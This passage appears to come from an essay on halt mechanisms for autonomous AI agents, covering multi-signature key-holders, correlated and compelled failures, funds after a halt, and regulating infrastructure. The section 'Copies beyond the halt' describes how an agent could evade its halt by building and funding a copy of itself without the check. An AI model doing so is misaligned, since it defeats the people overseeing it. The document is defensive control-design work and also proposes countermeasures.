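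The same nine people could instead renew an agent's permission each week, which would take five signatures. The chance that too few are available in any one week is 0.09%, which adds up to about 4.5% over a year. If the agent stopped only after two missed weeks in a row, and availability in one week didn't affect the next, the yearly risk would fall to about 0.004%.

### Holders who fail together

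These results depend heavily on the holders being independent. If all nine worked for one company, and a single break-in or court order could reach all of them, the chance of each kind of failure would be 10%, the same as with a single holder.

Ronin, a blockchain built for a computer game, had nine validators, five of which had to sign each withdrawal. The company Sky Mavis ran four of them. In March 2022, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*, an attacker took control of those four and a fifth run by another organisation, and stole 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in stablecoins. Ronin's *Back to Building* says that the attacker had compromised a Sky Mavis employee, and that nobody noticed the theft for six days.

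Suppose one company holds four of the nine keys, five independent people hold one each, and each of these six holders has a 10% chance of being corruptible. An attacker who has corrupted the company needs only one of the five people, so a wrongful halt is possible about 4.1% of the time, or 46 times as often as with nine independent holders. A needed halt also fails 4.1% of the time if each of the six holders has a 10% chance of being unavailable. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* calls this kind of correlated failure the most dangerous for agents that sign their own transactions, and warns that the agent, its rules and its signing system can all fail together if they share credentials or run in the same environment.

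Key-holders can also fail together because each expects someone else to act. Perez recounts how, in February 2026, travellers at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He later died. If the presence of eight others made each key-holder only 60% likely to respond, a needed halt would succeed 73% of the time, which is worse than with one reliable person. An on-call rota would help, as would a rule of publicly naming holders who fail to respond.

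Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, designs a record that makes key-holders answerable for their decisions. When an agent halts, the system collects evidence of what happened. A human then adds a decision and the reasons for it, and signs these together with the evidence so that neither the human nor the system can later alter the record unnoticed. In a version that required two signatures, all 2,000 attempts to get a decision accepted with one stolen key failed. This is good evidence that the software counts signatures correctly, but it doesn't show how easily somebody could corrupt two key-holders. Fernandez says the record does not stop a malicious key-holder. The design also lets the human decide to recalibrate the agent. A builder would have to remove that option to keep the halt separate from steering.

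### Compelled halts and threats

Builders have a serious reply. A government can force anyone who can halt an agent to do it, and that person can also influence the agent by threatening to halt it.

An ordinary AI service was both halted and modified in June 2026. Perez describes how the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It then trained a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had prompted the order, and restored general access on 1 July.

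Spreading the power among several people doesn't rule out compulsion. In April 2026 the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, froze about $71 million in stolen ether, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Nine of the council's twelve members voted for the freeze, Ellis reports in *Arbitrum Freezes $71M in ETH Linked to Kelp DAO Hack* (2026). Arbitrum said that only a further decision by its own governance could move the money. But within two weeks, ForkLog reports, people with a 2015 judgment against North Korea had obtained a court order that stopped Arbitrum from returning it. The council had also moved the ether to a different wallet, and the power to take funds is more useful to a government than the power to stop an agent from spending them.

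Builders can make it harder for a government to compel enough holders by choosing them from different countries. If a government controls two of the nine, and each of the other seven independently has a 10% chance of giving in, it can get five signatures about 2.6% of the time. If it controls four, the chance rises to 41%. Allied governments might act together, so whether the countries are likely to cooperate matters more than how many there are.

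A threat works only if somebody can give the government what it wants. Anthropic could train a new filter, but a developer who has sealed an agent cannot change its behaviour, so the government can only shut the agent down or leave it alone. Schelling's point about binding oneself therefore applies even though the agent has an off-switch. This defence may fail if the agent reads public posts, because it may see the threat and its model may comply. The developer could restrict what the agent reads, but that would make it somewhat less useful.

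Holders could also let the agent run and stop it only when it was about to do something they disliked. If they could halt and resume it at will, they could veto one action after another. A single-use halt makes this harder, because blocking one decision uses up the switch, and if the halt is also permanent, it ends everything else the agent does. Vetoes are also harder to use if the agent does not announce its plans in advance. Holders keep some influence, but the agent's clients can see each halt and leave in response, whereas they would not know if an operator were steering it in secret.

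### Uses that need an unstoppable agent

The builders' reply is decisive when the likely opponent is a government that can reach most of the holders, or when no acceptable group of holders exists. An agent that pays dissidents' lawyers under a dictatorship might need to be unstoppable. So might one whose purpose is to carry out a threat, such as publishing compromising files if its owner disappears, because an enemy who could halt it would have little to fear. That use appeals to blackmailers at least as much as to whistleblowers. People who believe that AI systems should own themselves would also reject letting anyone else halt them, but on principle.

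Even some of these cases don't need an agent. Once documents are on thousands of computers, a censor has to remove every copy, and no program has to keep running to keep them available. A simple contract can pay a fixed monthly sum to a lawyer's address. A task requires an unstoppable agent only if it is ongoing, calls for judgement and has an enemy who could compel the key-holders.

Most of the uses that builders described to Hu and colleagues fall outside this group, and those uses are compatible with a public halt that cannot redirect the agent.

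### Money after a halt

A halt stops an agent from taking further action but does not undo what it has already done. Perez lists sent messages, placed orders, payments and changed records among the effects that no interruption can reverse. The agent may also be holding other people's money when it is halted, and the rule for what happens to that money has to be in the attested code before anyone deposits any.

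The choice of rule affects who has a reason to abuse the switch. If the money goes to the key-holders, they profit from a halt. As the escrow example showed, people can also abuse a rule that freezes or refunds the money. For escrow, it would be better to stop accepting new jobs, pay out on those the agent has already judged, and send the rest to an arbitrator whom both parties chose when the client made the deposit. A client trying to avoid payment would then have to corrupt the arbitrator as well as five key-holders.

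Restarting can also be unfair to people who could do nothing during the halt. On Aave, a lending service, borrowers cannot repay loans or add collateral while an asset is paused. When the pause ends, others could seize the collateral of anyone whose loan had become too risky in the meantime. A proposal reproduced by Goverland describes the remedy, a grace period during which nobody can seize collateral. An agent that manages loans or trades would need something similar.

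### Copies beyond the halt

If every copy of an agent runs the same sealed program, each will check the same ledger entry, so one halt will stop them all. This is an advantage over unplugging one machine, which leaves the other copies running.

An agent that can write code and rent servers could get around the check by building a copy of itself without it, and no signature on the ledger would affect that copy. The builder can withhold those permissions, or set up the wallet to pay only programs with the original attestation. The altered copy would then start without the agent's money, although it might earn or steal its own. A spending cap limits how much the agent can send the copy before being halted. If the cap is $500 a day and the key-holders halt the agent within a day, the copy has enough to run for about three weeks at $24 a day.

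Expiry also helps, because an altered copy loses access to any account or contract that requires a current renewal. A host that can forge attestations may still defeat any of these measures. A builder who plans to let an agent reproduce has to put the halt and these measures in place before the agent makes its first copy.

### Who could require a halt

Existing law offers little help. Perez examined forty sets of rules on AI from several countries and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None covers the servers, chips or electricity that a running agent uses, and no single set fully specifies how to coordinate a halt or when the system may restart.

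*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) explains why simply extending such laws might not work. It describes a "governance vacuum" with two gaps. There is an accountability gap if nobody can identify a person responsible for an agent, and an incapacitation gap if that person is known but cannot change or stop it. Tornado Cash is an example of an incapacitation gap, since convicting its developers did not stop its contracts.

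They propose regulating the infrastructure instead. Makers of sealed hardware, communities that run blockchains, maintainers of core software and product certifiers are easier to find than an anonymous builder. One draft standard for Ethereum, ERC-8183, releases payment for an agent's work only after an evaluator approves it, and lets developers attach further conditions. If a condition is not met, the payment fails, so nobody has to find and punish the offender. Such a condition could require proof that the agent's attested code contains a working halt. A compute network could likewise refuse to run sealed programs that lack one.

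Agents could avoid such rules by moving to a more permissive network, much as bitcoin miners left China after it banned mining in 2021. Hu and Rong accept this, but think it is easier to coordinate a few infrastructure providers than to pursue agents with no known owner. They are more worried that those providers would gain power without democratic control. Whoever certified halts could exclude agents for political reasons. Hu and Rong therefore want people to be able to contest and revise the rules, perhaps with clauses that make them expire after a time.

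A requirement could leave the choice of key-holders to the builder, which would reassure people who fear governments. But a builder who wanted to evade it could name nine friends, or create nine keys and keep them all. Attestation can prove that the program will stop when it receives five signatures, but not that five different people hold the keys. A certifier would have to check that by finding out who the holders are and whom they work for. Publishing their names would let clients check too, but it would also tell a thief or a government whom to approach.
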